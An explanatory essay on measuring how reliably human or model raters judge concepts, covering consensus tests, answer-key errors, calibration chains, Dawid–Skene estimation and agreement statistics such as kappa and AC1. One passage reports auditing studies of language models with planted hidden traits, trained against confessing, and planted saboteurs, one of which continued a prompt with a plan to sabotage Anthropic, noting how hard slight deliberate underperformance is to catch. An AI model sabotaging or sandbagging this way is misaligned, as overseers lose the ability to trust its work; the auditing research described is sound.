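In an invented example, three raters judge the same 100 photographs and answer "present" on 47, 50 and 53 of them. Then V = 1 and B = 0.0024. The test statistic is (N − 1) × B/V, where N is the total number of answers, so it equals 299 × 0.0024 = 0.72. This is below 5.99, the threshold for three raters at a 5% risk of a false alarm, so the raters pass the consensus test. If they had answered "present" on 50, 53 and 32 photographs, the statistic would be 10.4 and they would fail.

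Passing can also mean the test was too weak to detect a difference. Kuselman and colleagues therefore calculate the risk of declaring a consensus that doesn't exist. If the three raters' long-run frequencies were 44%, 50% and 56%, a test with 300 answers would miss the difference about two times in three.

A shorter paper by the same researchers, *Interlaboratory comparison of categorical characteristics of a substance, material, or object* (2025), describes two applications. In one, an experienced technician and a trained novice from each of three laboratories sorted 14 flaws in photographs of welds into five categories, giving 84 answers. In the other, 45 laboratories judged how strongly water samples smelled. The organisers had prepared the samples with a chemical that produces a chlorine smell, so they knew what kind of smell to expect. They had no reference for whether it counted as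 "weak" or "noticeable", so they relied on consensus to determine its strength.

The statistic for categories depends only on how often each rater gives each answer. Two raters who each mark 50 of 100 photographs as "present", but never the same ones, would pass with a perfect score. The method therefore suits repeated tests of one material better than tests on different photographs, where the tester also has to compare the answers item by item.

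Neither comparison detects an error that all the raters share. Suppose a twig's shadow falls across the bird's chest in ten photographs of plain birds, and all three raters mistake it for stripes. They would have given the same answers if those ten birds had stripes, so every statistic calculated from the answers would also be the same. Only evidence from outside the group can distinguish the two cases. Kuselman and colleagues allow a well-tested consensus to assign a category to a new reference material, but call for an investigation if laboratories agree with one another and differ from a certified category.

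### How errors in the key change a rater's score

Reference answers will contain some mistakes, whatever their source. Take a balanced set in which 5% of the labels are wrong, independently of the rater's own mistakes. Of 100 photographs labelled "present", 95 show stripes and 5 don't. The invented rater says "present" on 88% of the first group and 6% of the second:

recorded sensitivity = 0.95 × 0.88 + 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.839

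recorded specificity = 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.12 = 0.899

A perfect rater would score only 0.95 on both. If the tester knows the share e of wrong labels, and the errors really are independent, the calculation can be reversed:

sensitivity = [(1 − e) × recorded sensitivity − e × (1 − recorded specificity)] / (1 − 2e)

Here that gives (0.95 × 0.839 − 0.05 × 0.101)/0.90 = 0.88. Swapping the two recorded rates gives the specificity, 0.94.

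The effect of wrong labels depends heavily on the balance of the set. In 1,000 photographs at the working prevalence of 10%, there are 100 striped chests and 900 plain ones. If 5% of the labels are wrong in each group, the key marks 95 striped chests and 45 plain ones as "present", so nearly a third of the items marked "present" are plain. The rater's recorded sensitivity falls to (95 × 0.88 + 45 × 0.06)/140 = 0.62, while the recorded specificity stays at 0.94.

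It matters just as much that the key's errors are independent of the rater's. Suppose that, in the balanced set, the people who made the key were misled by the same shadows and missed the same faint streaks as the rater, so that all ten wrong labels coincide with the rater's own mistakes. The rater now matches the key on 93 of 100 "present" items and 99 of 100 "absent" ones. The 5% of wrong labels lowered the rater's scores in the first case but raises them here. The correction inflates them further, from 0.93 to 0.98 for sensitivity and from 0.99 to 1.04 for specificity. Specificity can't exceed 1, so the tester would notice the problem here, but milder cases wouldn't produce an impossible value.

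### A chain from constructed pictures to a working rater

Each link in a calibration chain adds uncertainty, which can be bounded when each item has only two permitted answers. If a reference is wrong on a share b of items and a rater disagrees with it on a share d, the rater's error rate is between d − b and d + b. It is d − b if the rater disagreed with the reference on every item the reference got wrong, and d + b if the rater repeated all of those errors.

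An invented chain for "striped chest" might have three links:

| Link | Comparison | Disagreement | Resulting error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tester paints stripes onto 100 photographs of plain birds, leaves 100 others plain and inspects the results | – | Constructed answers: up to 1% |
| 2 | Three ornithologists judge the 200 pictures, and the majority answer counts | 4% | Panel: 3% to 5% |
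| 3 | The panel labels 200 ordinary photographs, half of them "present", and the working rater judges them | 13.1% | Rater: 8.1% to 18.1% |

The 13.1% disagreement at the third link is the average expected when the invented rater is compared with a panel that is wrong on 5% of items, independently of the rater. The rater's true error rate on a balanced set is 9%, near the bottom of the range. A tester who could justify assuming independence could calculate that rate as (0.131 − 0.05)/0.90 = 0.09. Without that assumption, the tester has to report the whole range, which the limited number of photographs widens further.

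The table leaves out one source of doubt. The panel's error rate of 3% to 5% comes from painted stripes, but the third link applies it to ordinary photographs. If real stripes are harder to see, the panel makes more mistakes than the chain allows for. A tester could check this by having someone examine museum specimens by hand, then showing the panel photographs of those specimens with the chest in view.

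### When the model reads the concept better than people do

The panel is a poor reference for a model that outperforms it. Suppose a model judges 98% of photographs correctly and the panel 95%, with independent errors. A tester who takes the panel's answers as the truth would score the model at 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 93.2%, the share of photographs on which the model and the panel agree. A weaker model that copies all the panel's answers would score 100%.

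Replacing the model's values with the panel's would also do harm. The two disagree on 6.8% of photographs, with the model right on 4.9% and the panel right on 1.9%, so the replacement would introduce an error in 72% of disagreements.

The highest reference in the chain then has to be something that doesn't depend on reading the photograph, such as the bird itself or a constructed picture. If specimens are scarce, the tester may examine only the cases where the model and the panel disagree, but this misses the errors they share. Shared errors affect only 0.1% of photographs in this example, but a model trained on the panel's labels would probably share many more of the panel's errors.

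Some concepts can't be checked against a fact that is independent of people's judgment. Whether a sentence is an apology depends largely on what competent readers understand by it. A model can apply the definition more consistently than any one reader, but if it disagrees with what all careful readers conclude after discussion, it is more likely to be using a different concept than to be reading better. Known answers are even harder to establish for features. A tester can write passages in which a character feels guilty, and so know the right answer for those passages, but this doesn't show what a feature labelled "guilt and shame" represents when the model itself does something wrong.

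### Reference items that give a misleading score

Reference items are often easier than real work, because their makers prefer items with clear answers. The invented rater might detect 72 of 75 bold patterns and 16 of 25 faint ones, which together give the earlier 88 of 100. If half of the striped chests in working photographs are faint, the same rater's sensitivity there is 0.80 rather than 0.88. Metrologists call a reference material "commutable" if it behaves in a test as ordinary samples do, and ISO 33406 recommends a statement about commutability where it affects the material's use.

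How hard a planted trait is to find depends on how researchers planted it. Sheshadri and colleagues tested an automated investigator, itself a language model, on their 56 models. With its most successful tool, it identified the trait in 58.0% of runs across all the models. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models that had learned the trait from invented documents and had the weaker of the two kinds of training against confessing. Anthropic reports that models that learned the trait from documents confess on more than half of the test prompts if they have no training against confessing. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that their saboteurs were easy cases too. The saboteurs acted openly and also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic. It would be much harder to catch a model that only worked slightly below its ability.

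Raters also come to recognise items. If the invented rater remembers the answers to 20 of the 100 striped photographs from an earlier test, the recorded sensitivity rises from 0.88 to 0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.88 = 0.904 with no gain in skill. Even new constructed items can be recognisable, for instance if painted stripes have sharper edges than real ones. One of the planted saboteurs, when given the words "The next time I'm deployed", continued with a plan to sabotage Anthropic. Treutlein and colleagues think this may be a side effect of the training method. An auditor who learned to rely on such signs would do well on planted models but could miss a real saboteur. Using fresh items and mixing them unmarked into ordinary work reduces this risk.

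The raters being tested shouldn't also write the answer key. If three raters each have a sensitivity of 0.88 and make independent errors, and their majority vote becomes the key, each of them will agree with the key on 89% of photographs of striped chests, because their own vote helped set it. An equally good rater from outside the group will agree on only 85%.

Hiding the answers from the person tested solves only part of this problem. Bowman did not know which models were saboteurs, but he is also an author of the study and knew to look for sabotage. An auditor in a real audit has no such hint. The investigator in *AuditBench* also has to name the trait without a hint, but it may submit ten guesses, and another language model judges whether any is correct.

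## Estimating each rater's error rates

To measure how often a rater is wrong, a tester mixes reference items into the rater's normal work and compares the answers with the key. The items are unmarked because a rater who knows which photographs are the test may look at them more carefully than at the rest. Mixing also keeps the share of striped chests close to what the rater is used to. If the tester adds the 200 reference photographs from the invented example to 2,000 ordinary ones, 10% of which show stripes, then 300 of the 2,200 show stripes, or 13.6%. In a separate test, half of the photographs would show stripes, and a rater who noticed might start to say "present" more readily.

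For each concept, the tester then sorts the answers into a confusion table like the one that gave the invented rater a sensitivity of 88/100 and a specificity of 94/100. A real rater had similar figures in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), where the language model GPT-5.4 judged whether comments by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so its sensitivity was 0.87 and its specificity 0.97.

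### How precisely 200 items fix the rates

Another 100 photographs of striped chests probably wouldn't give exactly 88 correct answers again, so each rate needs an interval. Most textbooks use p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed share and n is the number of items. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that this interval often contains the true share less than 95% of the time, and that how often it does so varies erratically. With 100 items, it contains the true share 95.2% of the time if that share is 0.106, but only 91.1% of the time if it is 0.107. The problem is worst when the true share is near 0 or 1, as it is for good raters. A rater with 100 correct answers out of 100 would get an interval of zero width, even though 100 items can't prove that a rater is perfect.

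One of the alternatives that Brown and colleagues recommend is the Wilson interval. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For the invented rater, this gives 0.80 to 0.93 for sensitivity and 0.88 to 0.97 for specificity. For 100 correct answers out of 100, it gives 0.96 to 1.

The formula assumes that the items are independent. A tester learns less from twenty photographs of one bird than from photographs of twenty birds, because whatever misleads the rater in one photograph of a bird may also mislead them in the others. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* allowed for related items in its intervals by resampling whole papers instead of single pairs of comments.

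### What "present" is worth when the concept is rare

Someone who acts on a rater's answer needs to know how likely it is to be right, which depends on the prevalence. Suppose 100 of 1,000 working photographs show a striped chest. The invented rater says "present" on 88 of those 100 and on 0.06 × 900 = 54 of the others, so 88 of the 142 "present" answers are right, or 62%. An "absent" answer is right 98.6% of the time, but answering "absent" for every photograph would be right 90% of the time.

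The 62% could be as low as 42% if both rates are at the low ends of their intervals, or as high as 79% if both are at the high ends. Nearly all of this range comes from uncertainty about specificity. Varying sensitivity across its interval, with specificity held at 0.94, changes the figure only from 60% to 63%, while varying specificity alone changes it from 44% to 78%. Specificity matters more because there are nine plain chests for every striped one, so each extra percentage point of false alarms adds nine wrong answers to the 88 right ones.

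The test therefore needs many absent items. The table shows what a larger number would achieve if the rater kept giving false alarms on 6% of them and sensitivity were exactly 0.88:

| Absent items | False alarms | 95% interval for specificity | Chance that "present" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.88–0.97 | 44–78% |
| 200 | 12 | 0.90–0.97 | 49–74% |
| 500 | 30 | 0.92–0.96 | 54–70% |
| 1,000 | 60 | 0.92–0.95 | 56–68% |

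Rarer concepts require a much lower false-alarm rate. At 1% prevalence, a "present" answer from the invented rater is right only 13% of the time. For such answers to be right more often than wrong, the rater's false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.9%. To show that with 95% confidence, the rater would have to judge about 340 items where the concept is absent without a single false alarm.

In *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025) propose expressing uncertainty about a category by giving a probability for each possible category. They wrote about machine classifiers, but the same form suits a human rater. When the invented rater answers "present", the uncertainty statement would be "striped 62%, plain 38%".

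### Correcting a total

The calculation above needs the prevalence, which the tester can estimate from the rater's own answers. If r is the share of photographs that the rater calls "present", then

prevalence = (r + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The invented rater says "present" on 14.2% of the working photographs, which gives an estimated prevalence of (0.142 − 0.06)/0.82 = 0.10. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, point out that it still works when prevalence differs between the reference items and working use. It requires the rater's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in both. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* applied its two rates to 65,704 pairs, including pairs of comments by two human reviewers, a kind missing from its reference set. It calls the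 assumption that the rates stay the same plausible but untested.

Lee and colleagues also give a rule for dividing a fixed number of reference items between present and absent to make the corrected prevalence as precise as possible. For the invented rater at 10% prevalence, the rule gives about four absent items for each present one. Splitting 200 items this way instead of equally reduces the uncertainty they contribute from about ±5.2 to ±4.2 percentage points.

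The correction can fail badly when the reference set is small. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three absent items for one of its catalogues, and three of the four corrected shares were negative. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the correction shrank the difference between two versions of a system from 11.3 to 3.2 percentage points. With 48 reference items per version, the interval for the corrected difference included zero, so the result was inconclusive. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity sum to little more than 1, as they do for a rater who is almost guessing. If the sum is 1.05, an error of one point in r moves the result by 20 points.

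Errors can also cancel out in a total. The judge model in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, but together they changed the overall share by only 4 points.

### Separate rates for each concept

Overall accuracy can make a useless rater look better than a useful one. When a concept is present in 5% of cases, a rater who always says "absent" is right 95% of the time, while the invented rater is right 93.7%. Two raters with the same accuracy can also differ in how much their edits help a model.

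Averaging a rater's accuracy over concepts also hides how much it varies between them. Suppose a rater judges 99% of striped chests correctly but only 83% of rufous bellies, because they see reddish brown as red. A tester who relied on the 91% average would trust the rater too much on bellies and too little on chests.

One photograph can serve as a reference item for many concepts, so estimating separate rates for each concept doesn't require separate sets of photographs. But a random set of 200 photographs will contain only about two examples of a concept that appears in 1% of photographs, so the tester has to add more. Some estimates will also be misleading by chance when there are many concepts. The bird model of Koh and colleagues has 112 attributes, and even if all the 95% confidence intervals work as intended, about 6 of the 112 for sensitivity will miss the true value.

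### Separating the rater's ability from the difficulty of the items

Suppose one rater detects 96% of the stripes in a set of photographs and another detects 64% in a different set. The first may be a better rater or may have had easier photographs. The Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, separates the two explanations by giving each rater an ability θ and each item a difficulty δ on the same scale:

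P(correct) = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ)).

The odds of a correct answer are therefore e^(θ − δ). A rater whose ability equals an item's difficulty is right half the time.

The metrologist Leslie Pendrill uses this model to treat a person as a measuring instrument. Just as a scale's reading depends on both the object and the scale, whether a person's answer is right depends on both the task and the person. In *Uniting Psychometric Modelling and Poisson Distributions*, Pendrill and Fisher (2026) apply the idea to counting dots, where the correct answers are known exactly. They reanalysed a study in which members of the Munduruku, an indigenous people of Brazil, judged the number of dots in clouds of up to ten. Above about five dots, the participants increasingly underestimated the number.

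Pendrill and Fisher set the difficulty of a cloud with G dots at ln G, reasoning that more randomly scattered dots contain more disorder. The formula then simplifies to P = e^θ/(e^θ + G). Someone with e^θ = 8 would count two dots correctly 80% of the time and eight dots 50% of the time. The researchers simulated people with different abilities, calculated how often each would succeed, and checked whether standard software could recover the abilities and difficulties they had put in. This tests the software but can't show that people behave as the model assumes. As a more relevant check, they also compared the simulated difficulties with those estimated from the original data. It would be much harder to know the difficulty in advance for a concept such as "apology", because nobody has a formula like ln G for it.

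The invented rater detected 72 of 75 bold patterns and 16 of 25 faint ones, so the odds of detection were 24 to 1 for bold patterns and 16 to 9 for faint ones, a ratio of 13.5. Under the model, this ratio is the same for every rater. A weaker rater who detects 90% of bold patterns, with odds of 9 to 1, should therefore have odds of 9/13.5, or 2 to 3, on faint ones and detect 40% of them. The tester can check this prediction and use it to estimate the weaker rater's sensitivity for any mix of bold and faint patterns.

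A tester can also use the model to decide which items to include. If the difficulties are known, the standard error of a rater's ability is 1/√ΣP(1 − P), where the sum runs over the items. The 75 bold patterns contribute 75 × 0.96 × 0.04 = 2.9 to the sum, and the 25 faint ones contribute 25 × 0.64 × 0.36 = 5.8. The faint patterns therefore provide twice as much information about the rater's ability, although there are a third as many.

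These benefits depend on strong assumptions:

- **One ability is enough.** A colour-blind rater may be excellent at stripes and poor at rufous bellies, so the two concepts need separate models. Present and absent items do too, because a rater who says "present" too readily will do well on the first and badly on the second.
- **All raters find the same items hard.** The model fails if experts are misled by photographs that beginners find easy.
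- **Only ability and difficulty matter.** Once both are known, one answer carries no information about another. Fatigue, or a shadow that misleads several raters, violates this.
- **Nobody succeeds by guessing.** In the model, the chance of success on very hard items approaches zero, but with two permitted answers a guesser is right about half the time.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

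The Rasch model needs to know which answers are right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate error rates when nobody knows. Their data included the judgements of several anaesthetists on the health of 45 patients before surgery, from the same written forms. The method assumes that each item has one true category, that each rater has fixed error rates, and that the raters' errors are independent once the true category is given. For a concept that is present or absent, it works as follows:

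1. Give each item a provisional answer, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat these answers as the key, and calculate the prevalence and each rater's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use those rates to calculate the probability that the concept is present in each item. To do this, multiply the prevalence by the probability of each rater's answer if the concept is present. Do the same for "absent", and divide the first product by the sum of the two.
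4. Return to step 2 with these probabilities in place of the provisional answers, so that an item with probability 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a present item and 0.3 of an absent one.
5. Stop when the estimates no longer change.

Suppose that three raters judge whether the chests in 1,000 photographs are striped, and half are. Each rater is equally accurate on striped and plain chests. All three agree on 510 photographs. Rater A disagrees with the other two on 110, B on 150 and C on 230. These invented counts are exactly what we would expect if A, B and C were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time and made independent errors.

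| Estimated accuracy | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| After one round | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Final estimate | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Comparing raters with the majority vote overstates the accuracy of the weaker ones, because their own votes helped decide it. When A disagrees with B and C, the algorithm's first round puts the odds that B and C are right at (0.85/0.15) × (0.77/0.23) ÷ (0.89/0.11) = 2.3, a probability of 70%, so it gives A some credit for those photographs. By the final round the probability has fallen to 51%, which means A is almost as likely to be right as B and C are when they agree against A.

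The method can also overrule a majority. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which two mediocre raters choose a category with a prevalence of 20% and a better rater doesn't. The probability that the category is correct is only 11%.

The data don't always determine the error rates. Two raters who judge the same photographs produce three independent numbers, but there are five unknowns: the prevalence and two error rates for each rater. With three raters there are seven numbers and seven unknowns. Even then, accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would fit the example as well as 90%, 80% and 70%, with all the answers reversed, so the tester has to assume that most raters do better than chance. With few items, the algorithm can also produce error rates of exactly 0 or 1. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical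 Ratings*, avoid such implausible results by starting from a weak assumption about how accurate raters usually are.

### When the raters share their mistakes

Now suppose that shadows and poor light lead all three raters to the wrong answer on 100 of the 1,000 photographs, half of them striped. The raters judge the other 900 as before. Their true accuracies are now 81%, 72% and 63%, but the algorithm estimates 90%, 83% and 74%. It assigns a probability of 99% to answers on which all three agree, yet only 81% of those answers are right. The model still fits the counts perfectly, so checking its fit would not reveal the error.

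This has happened in tests with language models as raters. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) had models judge whether claims were true, and used the Dawid–Skene method to estimate an upper limit on how often two models would accept the same false claim. For claims about film reviews, 51 of 78 pairs of models exceeded their limit, as did 9 of 105 pairs for short factual statements.

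Weighting raters by their accuracy doesn't solve the problem of correlated errors either. Kohli (2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) found that a majority vote of nine language models was right on 72% of items in one data set, but would have been right on about 94% if the models' errors had been independent. Across four data sets, the Dawid–Skene method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of such gaps, even with access to the correct answers.

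Assuming that each item has one true answer causes a different error. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied the method to safety ratings on which people reasonably disagreed. The method treated raters in the minority as incompetent and became too confident in the answer "unsafe", even when more than 100 people had rated each item. A shortage of ratings was therefore not the cause.

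Reference items make the method safer. *VGGSounder* (2025), a data set of labelled videos, fixed the answers for its reference items in advance and used each rater's errors on them as the starting estimates. It also gave its own experts much more favourable starting estimates, which is riskier. Walter and Irwig warned that treating a senior clinician as free of error biases the estimated error rates of everyone else.

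Reference items can also expose shared errors. If a set of 200 had the same proportion of misleading photographs as the example, rater A would be right on about 81%, give or take 5 points, so the algorithm's estimate of 90% would be clearly wrong. This only works if the people who made the answer key weren't misled by the same photographs.

### Scoring stated confidence

A rater can also state how likely each answer is to be right. To check these statements, the tester groups the answers to reference items by stated confidence and compares each group with the share that was correct. The result is a reliability table. Suppose the invented rater chose from three levels of confidence on the 200 reference photographs:

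| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 48–85% |
| 80% | 40 | 34 | 85% | 71–93% |
| 100% | 140 | 134 | 96% | 91–98% |

The first two groups are consistent with the rater's stated confidence. In the third, the rater claimed certainty and was wrong six times, so "certain" should count as about 96%. A model that accepts probabilities in edits could use these measured accuracies instead of guessed ones.

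The Brier score measures the quality of the stated probabilities. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, so lower is better. The squared differences in the groups above sum to 4.4, 5.2 and 6.0, which gives a score of 15.6/200 = 0.078. Raters get the best expected score by stating their true confidence.

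The rater who says "91%" every time would score 0.082, slightly worse than the invented rater, despite being perfectly calibrated. The invented rater's confidence is less well calibrated but more useful, because it separates some of the doubtful answers from the safer ones. Replacing the stated confidence levels with the measured shares of correct answers would improve the invented rater's score only to 0.075. Most of that remaining score comes from errors that the rater's confidence doesn't identify.

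A reliability table also depends on the prevalence, so the tester should make separate tables for "present" and "absent" answers. In the balanced test, 88 of the rater's 94 "present" answers (94%) were right, compared with 62% in working use, where the prevalence is 10%. Similarly, if a group of "present" answers is right 95% of the time in the balanced test, the odds of being right are 19 to 1, but at 10% prevalence they fall to 19 to 9, which is a 68% chance. The tester can correct for this by giving each absent reference item nine times the weight of a present one. Without this weighting, a rater whose confidence matched their accuracy in the test could be badly overconfident in ordinary work.

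## What agreement between raters shows and what it hides

Reference items take work to build, and many concepts have none. Researchers therefore often ask two or more people to judge the same items, then report how well they agree. This is easy, but the same two raters can look excellent or almost useless depending on how common the concept is and which items and formula the tester chose.

### Four statistics for two raters

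Suppose a second rater has the same error rates as the invented rater, a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.94, and the two make their mistakes independently. They both judge 1,000 photographs, of which 100 show a striped chest. On average, their answers would be:

| | Second rater: "present" | Second rater: "absent" |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: "present" | 81 | 61 |
| First rater: "absent" | 61 | 797 |

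Raw agreement, A, is the share of photographs on which the two raters give the same answer, (81 + 797)/1,000 = 0.88. But two people who never looked at the photographs would also agree often if both usually said "absent". The other three statistics are meant to correct for this chance agreement.

Cohen's kappa uses the agreement the raters would reach if each kept their own rate of "present" answers but handed them out at random. If the first rater says "present" on a share p₁ of items and the second on a share p₂, then

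κ = (A − C)/(1 − C), where C = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Each rater says "present" on 14.2% of the photographs, so chance agreement is C = 0.142² + 0.858² = 0.756, and κ = 0.50. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Krippendorff's alpha pools the answers. If q is the share of "present" among all 2N answers to N items, then

α = 1 − (1 − A)/D, where D = 2q(1 − q) × 2N/(2N − 1).

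D is how often two answers drawn at random from the pool would differ. Alpha is almost the same as kappa here because the raters say "present" equally often. The two measures differ more when one rater says "present" more often than the other. Suppose one rater says "present" on 80 of 100 photographs and another says it on only 40, all among those 80. Kappa is 0.29 but alpha is only 0.17, because kappa corrects for chance using each rater's own rate of saying "present", while alpha uses the pooled rate and so counts the difference between the raters' rates as disagreement. Alpha also has versions for more than two raters, missing answers and numerical scales.

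The statistician Kilem Gwet designed AC1 for cases where one answer is rare. It has the same form as kappa, with a different chance term:

AC1 = (A − C)/(1 − C), where C = 2q(1 − q).

Kappa's chance term approaches 1 as one answer becomes rare, while Gwet's approaches 0. For the two raters above, C = 0.244 and AC1 = 0.84.

### The same raters at three prevalences

Changing only the prevalence gives very different results:

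| Prevalence | Raw agreement | Kappa and alpha | AC1 | Chance that one rater's "present" is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 94% |
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 62% |
| 1% | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 13% |

Raw agreement rises because the raters agree on 89% of plain chests but only 79% of striped ones, and plain chests become more common. Kappa falls for a reason that is easier to see if we write it in terms of the error rates. For two equally good raters with independent errors,

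κ = P(1 − P)(sensitivity + specificity − 1)² / [r(1 − r)],

where P is the prevalence and r is the share of "present" answers. The top of the fraction is the variation in the answers that comes from real differences between photographs, and the bottom is all the variation. As stripes become rare, the top shrinks towards zero. The bottom shrinks much less, because the raters still give false alarms on 6% of plain chests.

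The fall in kappa is misleading as a measure of the raters' skill, since they are no worse at 1% prevalence than at 50%. But it is useful to a tester who wants to know how far to trust a "present" answer, because that answer is much less likely to be correct at 1%, and AC1 doesn't reflect this.

Some researchers prefer Gwet's approach for imbalanced data. For *CAVE* (2025), a data set of photographs containing something odd, three people rated each oddity on several scales. The complexity ratings were imbalanced, so the researchers also calculated AC2, a version of AC1 for graded scales, which they call "paradox-resistant". AC2 was 0.76, indicating much higher agreement than the more usual statistics did.

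AC1 can mislead too, because on a rare concept it can be high even when the raters have no ability at all. Suppose two people ignore the photographs and each say "present" at random 1% of the time. They agree on 98% of the photographs. Kappa is 0, as it should be, but AC1 is 0.98.

### What a kappa threshold can certify

Many projects accept labels once kappa passes a fixed threshold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual thresholds, with kappa above 0.6 counted as acceptable and above 0.8 as strong. The two raters in the example would pass the lower threshold on a balanced test and fail it on working photographs, even though they judge the same way in both. To reach 0.6 at 1% prevalence with the same sensitivity, they would have to cut their false alarms from 6% to about 0.4%. A kappa therefore can't be compared with a threshold, or with a kappa from another data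 set, unless the prevalence in the test set is reported.

Even with the prevalence known, there is a limit to what agreement can establish about error. When two raters give different yes-or-no answers, exactly one of them is wrong. It follows that

average error rate = half the rate of disagreement + the share of items on which both are wrong.

In the balanced test, the raters disagree on 16.2% of photographs and are both wrong on 0.9%. Each rater's error rate is half the disagreement rate plus the rate of shared errors, or 8.1% + 0.9% = 9%. An agreement study measures the disagreement rate but not the rate of shared errors. If both raters made exactly the same mistakes, each would still be wrong on 9% of photographs, but they would never disagree and kappa would be 1.

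Disagreement between raters therefore sets a minimum on their error rate, but even high agreement doesn't set a maximum, because raters can make the same mistake. A kappa well above 0 is evidence that the raters are responding to something the photographs have in common, but it doesn't show whether that is stripes or the species.

A tester without reference items should at least publish the four counts, since anyone can calculate every statistic above from them. The counts also show what a single statistic hides, such as the fact that at 10% prevalence, when one rater says "present", the other agrees only 81/142 = 57% of the time.

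### Judging every item twice

Two raters may disagree because they understand the concept differently or because each is inconsistent. To tell these apart, the tester needs to know how consistently each rater judges the same item when shown it again. This consistency is called repeatability, and agreement between raters is called reproducibility.

Factories face the same problem when inspectors sort parts into "pass" and "fail" by eye. Their usual solution is an attribute agreement study, which works for concept judgements too:

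1. Choose items in roughly the working mix, including borderline ones.
2. Have every rater judge every item alone, in random order.
3. Some time later, have the same raters judge the same items again in a new order, without access to anyone's earlier answers.
4. Compare each rater's two answers, then different raters' answers, and then all the answers with the key if there is one.

Raters who remember their earlier answers will look more consistent than they are. With photographs of birds, the tester can reduce this effect by mirroring each picture for the second round, which keeps any stripes on the bird intact.

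Step 4 gives more information if the items have known answers. Suppose the invented rater is wrong on 9% of a balanced set of photographs in each round and changes his answer on 6% of them between rounds. By the formula above, he is wrong both times on 6% of the photographs. About two-thirds of his errors in each round are therefore habitual, and a third look probably wouldn't fix them.

*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used a version of this design. It mixed five repeated questions into each annotator's set and reported annotators' agreement with their own earlier answers separately from agreement between annotators. Five repeats is very few, since a rater who changes their answer 20% of the time would still give the same answer to all five about a third of the time.

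### Splitting the variation into its sources

When every rater judges every item twice, the tester can divide all the variation in the answers among four sources. Suppose three raters judge 200 photographs twice, and they say "present" on 37%, 47% and 57% of them. The tester compares four kinds of pairs of answers (all the numbers are invented):

| Pair of answers | How often they differ |
|---|---|
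| Same rater, same photograph, different occasion | 6% |
| Different raters, same photograph | 18% |
| Same rater, different photographs | 48.5% |
| Different raters, different photographs | 50.5% |

If "present" counts as 1 and "absent" as 0, half of each figure is the variance from whatever differs within that kind of pair. Half of 6% is the variance from the occasion alone. Half of 50.5% is the total, because everything differs. Subtraction gives the rest:

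| Source | Calculation | Variance | Share | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item | (0.505 − 0.18)/2 | 0.163 | 64% | Some photographs get more "present" answers from everyone |
| Rater | (0.505 − 0.485)/2 | 0.010 | 4% | Some raters say "present" more readily |
| Rater by item | 0.18/2 − 0.010 − 0.030 | 0.050 | 20% | A rater consistently sees stripes in particular photographs where others don't |
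| Occasion | 0.06/2 | 0.030 | 12% | A rater changes an answer for no lasting reason |

Each source calls for a different response. A large rater share means people put the cutoff in different places, which a stricter rule or some shared practice may fix. A large rater-by-item share, as here, suggests raters use different cues, so the definition needs revising. Asking each rater twice and averaging the two answers reduces only the occasion share. Three raters are too few to estimate reliably how much raters in general differ in strictness.

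Agreement statistics estimate the item share, which is 0.64 here. Alpha for the three raters is about the same, at 1 − 0.18/0.505 ≈ 0.64. The same calculation for one rater's two answers gives 1 − 0.06/0.485 ≈ 0.88, so these raters agree with themselves much more than with one another.

A large item share doesn't show that the raters are right, because it can include errors they have in common. When the same shadows mislead all three raters, the calculation counts the result as a real difference between photographs, which increases the item share and makes the raters look better.

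For ratings on a scale, the intraclass correlation is the share of variation that comes from differences between the items rated. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), nine people gave 315 ratings of explanations of a neural network, on qualities such as faithfulness and usefulness. The intraclass correlation for one rater averaged only 0.066, or about 7%, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.021. But 78.4% of pairs of ratings were within one point of each other, and the researchers attribute the low correlations to systematic differences between more and less expert raters.

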